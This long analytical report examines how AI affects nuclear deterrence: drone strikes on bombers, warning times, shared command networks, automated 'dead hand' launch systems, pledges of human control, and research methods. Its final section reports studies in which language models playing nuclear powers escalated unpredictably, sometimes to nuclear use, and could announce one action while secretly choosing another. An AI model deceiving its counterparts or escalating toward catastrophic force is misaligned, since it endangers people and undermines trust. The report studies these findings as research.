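On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's strategic nuclear force with cheap drones. Ukraine's security service had spent 18 months preparing the operation, called Spiderweb. Agents smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on lorries. Russian drivers, unaware of their cargo, parked near the air bases, where operators opened the roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones.

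Estimates of the damage differ widely. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) reports an American assessment that the drones hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which compares videos with satellite images from before and after the attack, counts 12 destroyed, 2 damaged and 8 possibly damaged. Eleven of those 12 were bombers, including seven Tu-95MS, which can carry long-range nuclear missiles.

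Accounts also differ on how much AI contributed. The best-supported account is that operators flew the drones through Russian mobile phone networks with the help of ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that hobbyists use. It can keep a drone stable and on a planned route when the signal is slow or lost. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and completed the mission "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". Following a planned route does not require AI in the modern sense, and Janes thinks that operators probably steered the drones by hand at the end.

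Two CSIS papers differ on how much AI did in Ukraine's drone attack on Russian nuclear bombers. In *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar writes that Ukrainian teams reportedly studied old Soviet bombers in museums to find weak points such as fuel tanks. Bondar thinks images of these aircraft were probably used to train software that helped operators aim, but finds no public confirmation that AI carried out any strike by itself. In *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*, Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie write that the drones located and struck targets independently. Bondar's account fits the public evidence better because it separates what the software could do from what it is known to have done.

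The attack did not need AI to find its targets. Bombers are large, Russia has few runways long enough for them, and they stood in the open at known bases. The hard part was getting a weapon past air defences, which Ukraine did by using lorries and keeping the operation secret. The attack is therefore little evidence of whether AI can find a launcher hidden in a forest, but it shows how vulnerable a nuclear force can be when one of its protections is missing.

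Russia did not respond to the attack with nuclear weapons. Dahlgren and MacKenzie judge that it met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine, an attack that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. Yet the Kremlin's first public reaction was muted, and Dahlgren and MacKenzie saw no public sign of a change in nuclear posture. Russia had reacted more sharply when it believed the West was involved. In November 2024, after Ukraine struck Russian territory with Western missiles, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile into Ukraine.

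*Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) gives two reasons for Russia's restraint. Bombers account for only 12 to 13 percent of the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver Russia's nuclear weapons, so Russia could still retaliate. Russia had also used the bombers for years to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which in practice made them ordinary military targets. A further reason is that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no cause to fear that the drones were the start of a nuclear first strike. An American attack on the same aircraft could have raised that fear. A single case cannot show which reason mattered most.

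Russia's faith in deterrence helped leave its bombers exposed. Starchak explains that planners saw little urgency in building shelters because they assumed fear of a nuclear response would stop anyone from attacking nuclear forces. He warns that in the longer term Russia might make up for its losses by expanding its other nuclear forces without outside monitoring. When he wrote this, Russia had already suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which was due to expire in February 2026.

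### What a rival believes

An attacker must be almost certain that the chain will work against every launcher and submarine, but the state under threat has reason to worry if it even suspects that the chain might work. Lalwani doubts that an American president would accept without question an AI system's assessment of where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president's scepticism would help to restrain an attack, but Chinese leaders cannot see it. The evidence available to them includes satellite launches, new missiles and speeches about AI.

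A modest error in a rival's estimate of how likely each of its launchers is to be destroyed can greatly change how vulnerable it thinks its force is. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, suppose the true chance of destroying each one is 0.9 but the owner believes it is 0.99. The real chance of losing them all is about 1 in 38,000, but the owner thinks it is more than one in three, and will build, disperse and plan based on that figure. If the attacker makes the same mistake, the result could be even worse, because it would expect about one launcher to survive but would face about ten.

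Such errors are hard to correct. A state cannot easily prove that its tracking is poor, because the proof would reveal its methods and a rival might suspect it of hiding something better. The rival cannot test its decoys against software it has never seen, so both sides must guess how well the tracking would work.

China's behaviour may already reflect fears about the survival of its nuclear forces. Chinese strategists have expressed growing concern about American non-nuclear weapons, and CSIS expects China to have built about 350 new silos by the 2030s. The silos do little to protect China's missiles unless China can launch them before they are hit, and analysts also offer other explanations for the construction, including a wish for great-power status. Even without AI, accurate American warheads are enough to explain much of China's worry.

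A tracking system that would fail in a real war could still shake a rival's confidence in its ability to retaliate, and Horowitz expects this loss of confidence to lead states into riskier uses of AI.

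## Warning time, shared command networks and automated nuclear launch

A state that doubts whether its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can build more of them or hide them better. It can also arrange to fire them sooner, or to fire them even if its leaders are dead. These arrangements raise the danger of a mistaken launch. Their appeal depends partly on what an enemy could do by combining AI with fast missiles, cyber operations and satellites.

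### How many minutes a leader has

The time available to decide how to respond to a missile launch is the missile's flight time minus the time needed to detect the launch, check the report, and send and carry out an order. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks describes an American warning officer trained to evaluate and report an alert in less than two minutes. This speed preserves the president's option of firing back before the enemy's warheads land.

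If all these tasks take 10 minutes, a warhead that arrives in 25 minutes leaves 15 for a decision. A hypersonic glide vehicle that covers the same distance in 19 minutes leaves 9, so a 24 percent shorter flight cuts decision time by 40 percent. If a cyberattack also slowed the checking by 5 minutes, 4 would remain. If AI instead cut detection and checking by 3 minutes, leaders would have 12.

Neighbouring states would gain less from the same software. If a missile arrived in 8 minutes, as it might between India and Pakistan, the 10 minutes of tasks would take longer than the flight. AI that cut the tasks to 7 minutes would leave the leader one minute to think. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that people under pressure tend to rely on quick, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, instead of slower reasoning.

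Early detection helps only if the leader can believe the alarm. If a detector never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in ten years, and the chance of a real attack in an ordinary year is 1 in 1,000, about 1 percent of its alarms are real. Software that cut false alarms by 90 percent would raise that share to about 9 percent. But if tensions raised the chance of attack to 1 in 10 that year, half of the original detector's alarms would be real. An officer who would rightly dismiss an alarm in a calm year might have no good response to one in a crisis.

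On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system Oko falsely showed an incoming American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a malfunction. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack, because his superiors could have doubted it too. Oko did not use modern AI, and the incident can support either side of the debate about automation. A person caught the machine's error, but better software might not have raised the false alarm. Automation bias might also make it harder for an officer in Petrov's position today to doubt a system with an excellent record.

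Optimists expect AI to make warning more accurate by processing more data. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that this is less useful against a rival with a small arsenal, because a small arsenal produces less data. The benefit would be greatest for states that monitor the United States, Russia and, increasingly, China.

### Attacks on shared networks

Leaders may also have to interpret damage to their own command systems. Entanglement is the use of the same sensors, networks or bases for conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, argued in his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* that the vulnerability of command systems raises the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

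*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, describes several ways in which conventional and nuclear forces can be entangled. A state may keep both kinds of weapon in the same place, use missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, or send orders to both forces through one network. A strike on its conventional forces may then look like an attack on its nuclear forces, and a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons may launch them on warning of an attack.

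Satellites that detect missile launches warn of nuclear attack, but they can also help to defend ships and bases against conventional missiles, so an enemy has reason to blind them in a purely conventional war. Cyber operations are even harder to interpret than attacks on satellites, because an intruder who only wants to read messages may look much like one preparing to cut the network. AI could make such operations faster and more numerous. Targeting software might also recommend attacking a communications site for its conventional value without any record that nuclear orders pass through it.

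A simple calculation illustrates the effects and limits of entanglement. A hypothetical government at war thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its rival plans a nuclear first strike, which would certainly begin with an attack on the government's warning satellites.

| | Satellites serve nuclear forces only | Satellites serve both kinds of force |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a purely conventional campaign hits them | 1% | 50% |
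| Chance that they come under attack at all | 3% | 51% |
| Chance, after an attack on them, that a nuclear strike is coming | 67% | 4% |

An attack on shared satellites is weaker evidence of a nuclear strike, because the rival had an ordinary military reason to hit them. But it is about 17 times as likely, and the government loses its satellites whatever the rival intended. A government that was sure its submarines would survive could wait at 4 percent, but one that expected to lose everything in a first strike might not.

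Attacks on American systems could also create this danger. Yuan reports that Chinese thinking on entanglement includes weighing the benefits and risks of pre-emptive strikes on American dual-use satellites in a regional war, for example over Taiwan. A state could reduce the danger by building separate networks, but these are expensive, and a government may even hope that sharing will deter its rival from attacking.

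### Firing sooner, delegating or automating

A government that expects to lose its missiles, its leaders or its communications can change how it would launch.

| Arrangement | What it guards against | Who decides to launch | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Loss of missiles on the ground | The leader, within minutes, relying on sensors | A false alarm |
| Pre-delegation | Death of the leader or loss of contact | Commanders in the field | A commander who misjudges the situation or acts without authority |
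| Automated launch | Death of the leader, loss of contact, or officers who refuse | Software, under rules that leaders set earlier | An error, a hacker, or a situation that the rules did not foresee |

These arrangements can also be combined with safeguards. The War on the Rocks article about the warning officer raises the possibility of a delayed order, which a president could give during the warning but which would take effect only after warheads had landed. This could allow retaliation even if the president were killed, without relying on the sensors being right.

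Automation removes the people who might catch a mistake, and it may act too fast for anyone to intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike launched by mistake could not be reversed.

Fear of decapitation may be growing. Yuan notes that the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 killed much of its top leadership within hours. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but a ruler who has them could conclude from the strikes that he needs a way to ensure retaliation after his death.

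### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to allow retaliation if a nuclear strike cut off its leadership. Once switched on, the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion using radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a protected bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers there would launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining missiles.

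Perimeter's software determined when launch authority passed to officers in a bunker, but those officers still had to act, so the system was closer to pre-delegation than to a machine that starts a war by itself. It automated part of the launch decision, whereas the American Emergency Action Message system automatically delivered the launch order to commanders once a person had activated it.

Requiring both a sensor report of an explosion and a loss of contact with Moscow makes a mistake much less likely in peacetime. If the sensors wrongly reported an explosion on one day in 1,000, and contact with Moscow failed on one day in 1,000 for unrelated reasons, both would happen on the same day only once in a million days. But in a conventional war that had already cut Moscow's communications, a sensor error alone would be enough, raising the risk to one day in 1,000. Attacks on shared networks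 could thus disable a safeguard during a war, when it matters most.

Perimeter could also have reduced the pressure to launch quickly, because a leader who trusted it could wait through a doubtful alarm, knowing that his death would not prevent retaliation. But it could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it, as the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove* says of a doomsday machine. Experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some reports suggest that Russia still has it.

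In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States build its own dead hand, partly because new weapons leave less time to respond. A reply published there called the idea "a recipe for disaster" that exaggerated both the threat and the usefulness of future automation. One view in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, is that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. If that is right, the merits of automation depend on the country.

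### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz argues that the appeal of automating nuclear launch depends on a state's confidence in its second-strike capability. For example, a state with many submarines at sea might be 99 percent sure that it could retaliate, so automation could add at most 1 percentage point. A state that was only 40 percent sure might reach 90 percent with automation, a gain of 50 points for the same added risk of an accidental launch. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* had already argued in 2019 that the states most worried about their retaliatory forces would be the most willing to tolerate the risks.

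The table compares this prediction with what is publicly known about five nuclear powers.

| State | Confidence it could retaliate | Choices about automation | Does the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High, mainly because of its submarines | Promises a human "in the loop"; wanted a crew in its new bomber | Yes |
| Russia | Large arsenal, but conventionally weaker than the United States | Inherited Perimeter; developing Poseidon; no pledge of human control | Only with further conditions |
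| China | Smaller arsenal that American forces might find and destroy | Publicly supports human control; little is known about AI in its nuclear forces | Not on the public evidence |
| Pakistan | Small arsenal and a stronger neighbour | No clear public evidence of automated launch | Untested |
| North Korea | Very small arsenal and leaders who fear decapitation | A 2022 law provides for automatic nuclear retaliation if an attack endangers its command system | Probably |

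American policy fits the prediction best, but other factors, including trust in professional officers, could also explain it. Although the United States is highly confident that it could retaliate after absorbing an attack, it still trains officers to judge an alert in under two minutes.

Russia is harder to explain because the Soviet Union built Perimeter while it had thousands of nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter's list of requirements for retaliation offers a possible explanation because it separates surviving the attack from receiving the decision to retaliate. A state can be sure that its missiles would survive and still doubt that anyone would be alive to order their launch. This reconciles Perimeter with the prediction that governments automate when they lack confidence in their ability to retaliate, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because almost any state has some weakness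 that could explain automation after the fact. Analysts would need to judge a government's confidence before looking at what it automated.

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, is consistent with a desire for a weapon that could survive a first strike. In theory it could wait near the American coast for years. But radio works poorly under water, so Russia would have to choose between a weapon that might never receive its order and one that could act without it. Horowitz notes disagreement about how close Poseidon is to deployment.

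China is the clearest exception to the prediction. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts fear that American AI could weaken their country's ability to retaliate. Yet they show little trust in AI for nuclear command and stress human intervention. They worry about errors that nobody can explain, corrupted data and decisions made too fast. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for human control of all weapons systems that use AI.

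One explanation is that China is seeking security in other ways, by building more missiles and silos. Another is that its experts are more confident than outsiders assume. Yuan reports that they generally believe strategic stability will hold because nuclear powers can still protect their forces. Public statements are also easy to make, and China's are hard to check because it publishes very little about its nuclear command system.

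North Korea's law appears to support Horowitz's prediction, but "automatic" in the law may mean that officers have standing orders to launch, which requires no AI. Horowitz thinks Pakistan might also be tempted to automate launch, but it could instead respond to its vulnerability by giving commanders more authority, which is an older and simpler solution than software.

### Disobedient officers and rulers who want control

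Russia, China and North Korea may be insecure, but they are also autocracies, so their choices about automating nuclear launch may reflect domestic politics. Horowitz's argument that autocrats may automate because they distrust their soldiers also applies to nuclear weapons, since soldiers might refuse to launch.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader may instead be reluctant to switch on an automated system because he would lose personal control over the most important decision he could make. A ruler who bypasses his generals to direct conventional operations is unlikely to want software to decide when to start a nuclear war.

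The two claims conflict less if one distinguishes software that carries out a launch order from software that gives one. The first kind delivers an autocrat's order straight to the missiles, removing officers who might disobey but leaving him in charge, while the second launches in his absence and so takes the decision away from him. An autocrat should therefore want the first kind early and accept the second mainly when he fears that an attack would kill him. Perimeter suited such a ruler because he could leave it off until a crisis.

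Even automating only the delivery of launch orders would remove officers who, like Petrov, might question a mistaken warning. On this account, a secure autocrat would still have a reason to automate delivery, while a secure democracy that trusts its officers would have little. No public evidence shows whether any nuclear-armed autocrat has automated delivery for this reason.

### Experiments on automated threats

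Automation may also help a state to frighten others by making its nuclear threats more believable. Opponents may doubt a threat to launch nuclear weapons at a state that can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. They may doubt it less if a computer controls the launch, because the prospect of retaliation would not stop the computer. The threatening state would be like a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve.

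Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin would order the launch himself. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

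The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the public to one of two versions. The second, in February 2024, repeated it with about 1,060 people but removed a sentence stating that a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might let a person override it. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom read both versions in random order because the group was small.

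| Effect of the automated threat, compared with the ordinary one | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for a NATO attack with missiles or aircraft | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
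| Perceived chance that Russia would launch by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed a NATO attack, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read about the ordinary one. Between 42 and 47 percent in both groups still supported the attack. The automated threat did not make respondents significantly more afraid of Russia in general, or more willing to spend on defence or keep British nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected these increases, and think they did not occur because fear of Russia and opposition to disarmament were already so strong that there was little room for either to increase.

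The MPs thought a nuclear launch equally likely whether or not a computer was in charge, yet fewer of them would risk one if it was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimate for the computer, which nobody can reason with, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may also have expected voters to forgive a retreat more easily when the threat was unprecedented.

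The result is suggestive but small, since a nine-point difference among 117 people is about ten MPs. A person who reads both versions can also guess what the researchers want to compare. In the scenario, intelligence confirms that Putin has switched the system on, but in practice the main obstacle might be getting a rival to believe this. British MPs alone would not decide NATO's response, and in a real crisis they would hear from generals and allies before deciding anything.

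Suppose nevertheless that a ruler took the nine points as his gain in the chance of success. If he thought a nuclear war would be a thousand times as bad as gaining Estonia would be good, this would justify an added risk of accidental war of only about 1 in 11,000. He would have an incentive to automate if he thought his engineers could keep the risk below that, but not if he knew how often new military software fails. Even then, he may gain by pretending that he has automated.

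The experiments also suggest that even a state confident in its ability to retaliate has a reason to automate, which is to win a confrontation it started. Sceptics of nuclear coercion argue that nuclear threats rarely work for this purpose. They cite the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. Pakistan did not have an automated system, so the case cannot show whether one would have changed India's response.

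### Promises to keep people in control

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they would keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge. Sixty countries have endorsed an American-led political declaration on the responsible use of military AI, first issued in 2023.

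American law has moved more slowly on nuclear launch than these statements suggest. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A bipartisan group had sought such a ban since 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. Under the draft, AI could therefore still help to choose a president's targets or to supply the warning that led him to order a strike.

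The draft had not become law by early December. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House passed its version in July, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version to protest the war with Iran. In November lawmakers still hoped to pass a negotiated bill, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*.

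Rules for other autonomous weapons are also changing. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its directive on such weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). In June President Trump ordered an update of the directive. A Pentagon memo of 3 December plans a new command for autonomous warfare by next October (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*). A ban on automated nuclear launch would not stop autonomous conventional weapons from attacking a network that also carries nuclear orders.

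Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding covers far more than the 2024 agreement did, but what it requires for a nuclear launch is less clear.

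All these promises depend on what counts as human control. A person could be "involved" by approving each launch, by switching on a system before a crisis, or by writing its rules years earlier. Perimeter might satisfy some of the promises, because officers in a bunker had to launch the command rockets and the system used fixed rules instead of modern AI. Horowitz's more precise proposal would let states use AI for early warning and surveillance but keep a person in every launch decision, which would rule out automatic triggers.

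An insecure state might refuse even to promise human control over nuclear launch. If it fears an attack that would kill its leaders within minutes, it may value an automatic trigger more than it fears an accident. A state that uses nuclear threats for coercion also has a reason not to sign, since a credible promise of human control would weaken those threats. The states most willing to sign are thus likely to be those that would have kept people in charge anyway, so a list of signatories may be weak evidence of how much a promise has changed anyone's behaviour.

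Verification is another obstacle, because satellites cannot show whether software or an officer would give the final order. Openness might also help a rival improve its own systems, or reveal a weakness in command that the rival could attack. Yuan adds that China has declined to join declarations from an international forum on responsible military AI, apparently to avoid limiting its options. The United States also did not join the forum's declaration in February 2026.

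### Notification and other confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to make an unintended war less likely, such as sharing information, allowing observers, agreeing on rules for encounters or limiting readiness. They require less of an insecure state than a ban does, since a state can report an accident without giving up any weapon.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states could notify each other of accidents with AI-enabled systems, but he expects only modest results. He thinks its model, the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and that the new agreement would work best in peacetime. In a war, a government might suspect that such a notice was a trick.

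The United States and China have some basis for such an arrangement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they reached this agreement in September. But they have much less experience with such arrangements than Washington and Moscow had. Yuan notes that the two countries developed only limited military confidence-building measures between 1998 and 2015, and that their nuclear dialogue stalled at the level of unofficial experts.

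States could also share safety technology. During the Cold War, permissive action links, coded locks on nuclear weapons, made unauthorised use harder without making the weapons more powerful. Horowitz would like an equivalent for AI but says nobody yet knows how it would work technically. A method for testing whether warning software fails safely might also help a rival build better software.

Yuan reports that China has called for agreements that would ban AI-enabled weapons from attacking another state's strategic assets, a proposal closer to the source of China's own insecurity. Such a ban would give a threatened state some protection in return for keeping people in charge of its launches. The United States would find it hard to accept, because in a war over Taiwan it might want to strike networks that serve both China's conventional and nuclear forces. It would also be hard for either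 side to tell whether AI had guided a particular attack.

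## How researchers test these factors

No AI-driven nuclear crisis has happened, so researchers cannot compare states that handled one well with states that did not. Krause, Peh and Warren, in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, describe this as a basic difficulty with any advanced technology, because nobody has yet fully seen its effects. Researchers instead rely on evidence from past accidents, weapons purchases, questionnaires and games. Krause and colleagues add that a weapon can change a battle without changing what leaders decide, so evidence about how well it works is only indirect evidence about stability.

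### Nine states and eight boxes

Real crises would not settle the matter quickly, because few states have nuclear weapons. Researchers could reduce three of the conditions to two values each: regime type (democratic or autocratic), confidence in retaliation (high or low) and service culture (crews learn to question machines or to follow them). This would give eight combinations. A statistical model in which each condition's effect could depend on the other two would then have to estimate eight numbers from nine nuclear-armed states.

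The states are also unevenly spread across the conditions. The table sorts them roughly by two of these and leaves out service culture because there is no agreed measure of it for all nine states.

| | More confident of retaliating | Less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | United States, United Kingdom, France | India, Israel |
| Mixed | | Pakistan |
| Autocratic | Russia | China, North Korea |

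Analysts could dispute several of these classifications. Russia is also the only confident autocracy, so researchers could mistake something peculiar to Russia for an effect of combining confidence with autocracy.

Suppose that by 2035 Russia, China and North Korea had automated part of their nuclear launch systems and the other six nuclear-armed states had not. If three of the nine had automated at random, there would be a 1 in 84 chance of it being these three. Autocracy would explain the pattern better than chance, but all three also have the United States as their main rival and reason to fear its conventional forces, which would explain it equally well. Pakistan could help to separate the two explanations because it holds elections and faces a conventionally stronger neighbour, but its army has so much political influence that researchers might disagree about its regime type.

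Following the same states for longer adds little unless they change. Ten years of records on nine states would give 90 observations, but those from a state whose regime type stayed the same would mostly repeat the same comparison.

### Historical cases and statistics

Researchers using case studies can hold some conditions constant by choosing cases well. Patriot and Aegis crews served the same government and used similar technology, so regime type cannot explain the differences between them. Cases also show the order of events, which data comparing states at a single point in time do not. Case studies cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and one case usually differs from another in several ways.

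History is also a weak guide to rare disasters. Suppose historians agreed on 20 serious crises between nuclear powers, none of which ended in nuclear use. Even if the true risk of nuclear use had been 14 percent per crisis, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them led to it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, calls this survivorship bias, because the world can observe only the crises it survived.

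Cross-national statistics need many states and an event that has already happened. Studies of which states acquired armed drones meet both requirements, but they measure acquisition, not pressure to strike first. Counts of wording in China's *PLA Daily* measure what the Chinese military publishes. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) note in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that there is no large database of attacks on nuclear command networks, and that the relevant technical data are probably secret.

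### Survey experiments

Researchers use survey experiments to get around the shortage of real cases. They write two versions of a scenario that differ in one detail and randomly assign people to read one of them, so any difference in the two groups' answers is due to either that detail or chance. The studies of automated nuclear threats and of West Point cadets both used this method. The comparison of the cadets with the public was less conclusive because researchers cannot randomly assign people a military education.

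The main weakness of questionnaires is that answering one is very different from governing in a crisis. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to answer. When Schneider and colleagues presented the same scenario in an online wargame and in a survey, 97.5 percent of wargame participants answered the comprehension questions correctly, against 73 percent of survey participants.

### Wargames with people

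In a wargame, people play decision-makers for hours and have to argue with one another. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players in an exploratory wargame fought a conventional conflict using AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, which a purely technical study might have missed. The report suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although others may not see replacing crews with machines as a weaker security commitment.

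A single game can reveal such behaviour, but it is a poor way to measure it. To learn how much of the escalation came from machine speed, RAND would need other groups to play the same conflict with slower forces.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* compared players who knew the extent of a rival state's AI with players who did not. In early 2023, CSIS ran two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. Without telling the players, the designers had scripted Purple State's moves so that it escalated in each of three rounds, from a diplomatic crisis to large conventional strikes. The designers randomly assigned players to the two groups and otherwise gave them the same briefing.

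In the third round, players who did not know the extent of the rival's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response than the other group. They argued for escalating in order to de-escalate, hoping a stronger response would offset what they did not know. The groups did not differ significantly in their crisis strategy, in the part of the rival's military network they chose to attack, or in how they rated the nuclear risk of their choices.

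CSIS's conclusion that AI does not pose risks on its own goes beyond the evidence. No group faced a rival without AI, and both groups knew that the rival used it, so the games tested only the effect of knowing more about the rival's AI. With about 15 players in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, such as 20 percent of one group making a choice and 65 percent of the other. The nonsignificant results are therefore weak evidence of no effect. The one significant result may be a false positive, because a study that runs six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold has a 26 percent chance of at least one significant result even when there are no real effects. CSIS calls for more observations and a wider range of players.

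Schneider and colleagues ran a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams, between May 2018 and May 2020. They held sessions in places including Bangkok, Bergen, Argentina, Harvard and an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and finally online. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose neighbour, with similar forces, had seized a disputed region. Teams chose from 16 actions and wrote a plan for a mild crisis, then did the same for a severe one in which the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

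The game varied two conditions independently. Some teams had a secret cyberattack that could disable the rival's nuclear command network (an "exploit"), some learned that the rival could do the same to them (a "vulnerability"), and others had both or neither.

| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, mild crisis | Cyberattack on rival's nuclear command, severe crisis | Nuclear attack, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
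| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30% (both groups without an exploit together) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | As above | 0% |

The vulnerability mostly made players more cautious, since they doubted that their own weapons would work, although many theorists had expected the vulnerable teams to strike first out of fear. The danger came from the teams with the exploit, which grew confident enough to plan counterforce attacks. Judging by the percentages, eight teams used nuclear weapons, all among the 50 that had the exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, all eight would have had it by chance about once in 270 tries.

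The game concerned cyber weapons, but it bears directly on Horowitz's prediction that states unsure they could retaliate will turn to automation. Many vulnerable teams planned to hand launch authority to lower commanders or to machines, and one wrote of "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. The form's 16 actions did not include either option, so the evidence comes from what teams chose to write and does not show how much more often vulnerable teams made such plans than other teams did.

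The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. Each team made a single move with no live opponent, so the game could not show an escalation spiral between two sides. It also could not test the effect of regime type, because 71 percent of the players were American and all players represented the same fictional government.

Players may also trust an AI tool less in a game than they would at work. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command in which participants strongly discounted the output of AI decision-support tools. Knowing that they are in a study of AI reminds people to be suspicious of it, whereas the staff who reportedly relied on Maven before the Minab strike were doing routine work.

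### Simulations with language models

Language models can play far more wargames than people can. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries. Most escalated at unpredictable times, in rare cases to nuclear use. That year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

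Payne, of King's College London, built a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and State Beta had the larger army.

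In every turn, each model assessed its rival and predicted the rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender, through diplomatic pressure and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A nuclear-level choice had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident.

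Four of the seven scenarios ended after 12 to 20 turns. They were a race for minerals, an expected first strike, a threat to the regime's survival and a territorial standoff. The other three, a test of an alliance and two contests between a rising and a declining power, had no deadline.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
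|---|---|---|---|---|
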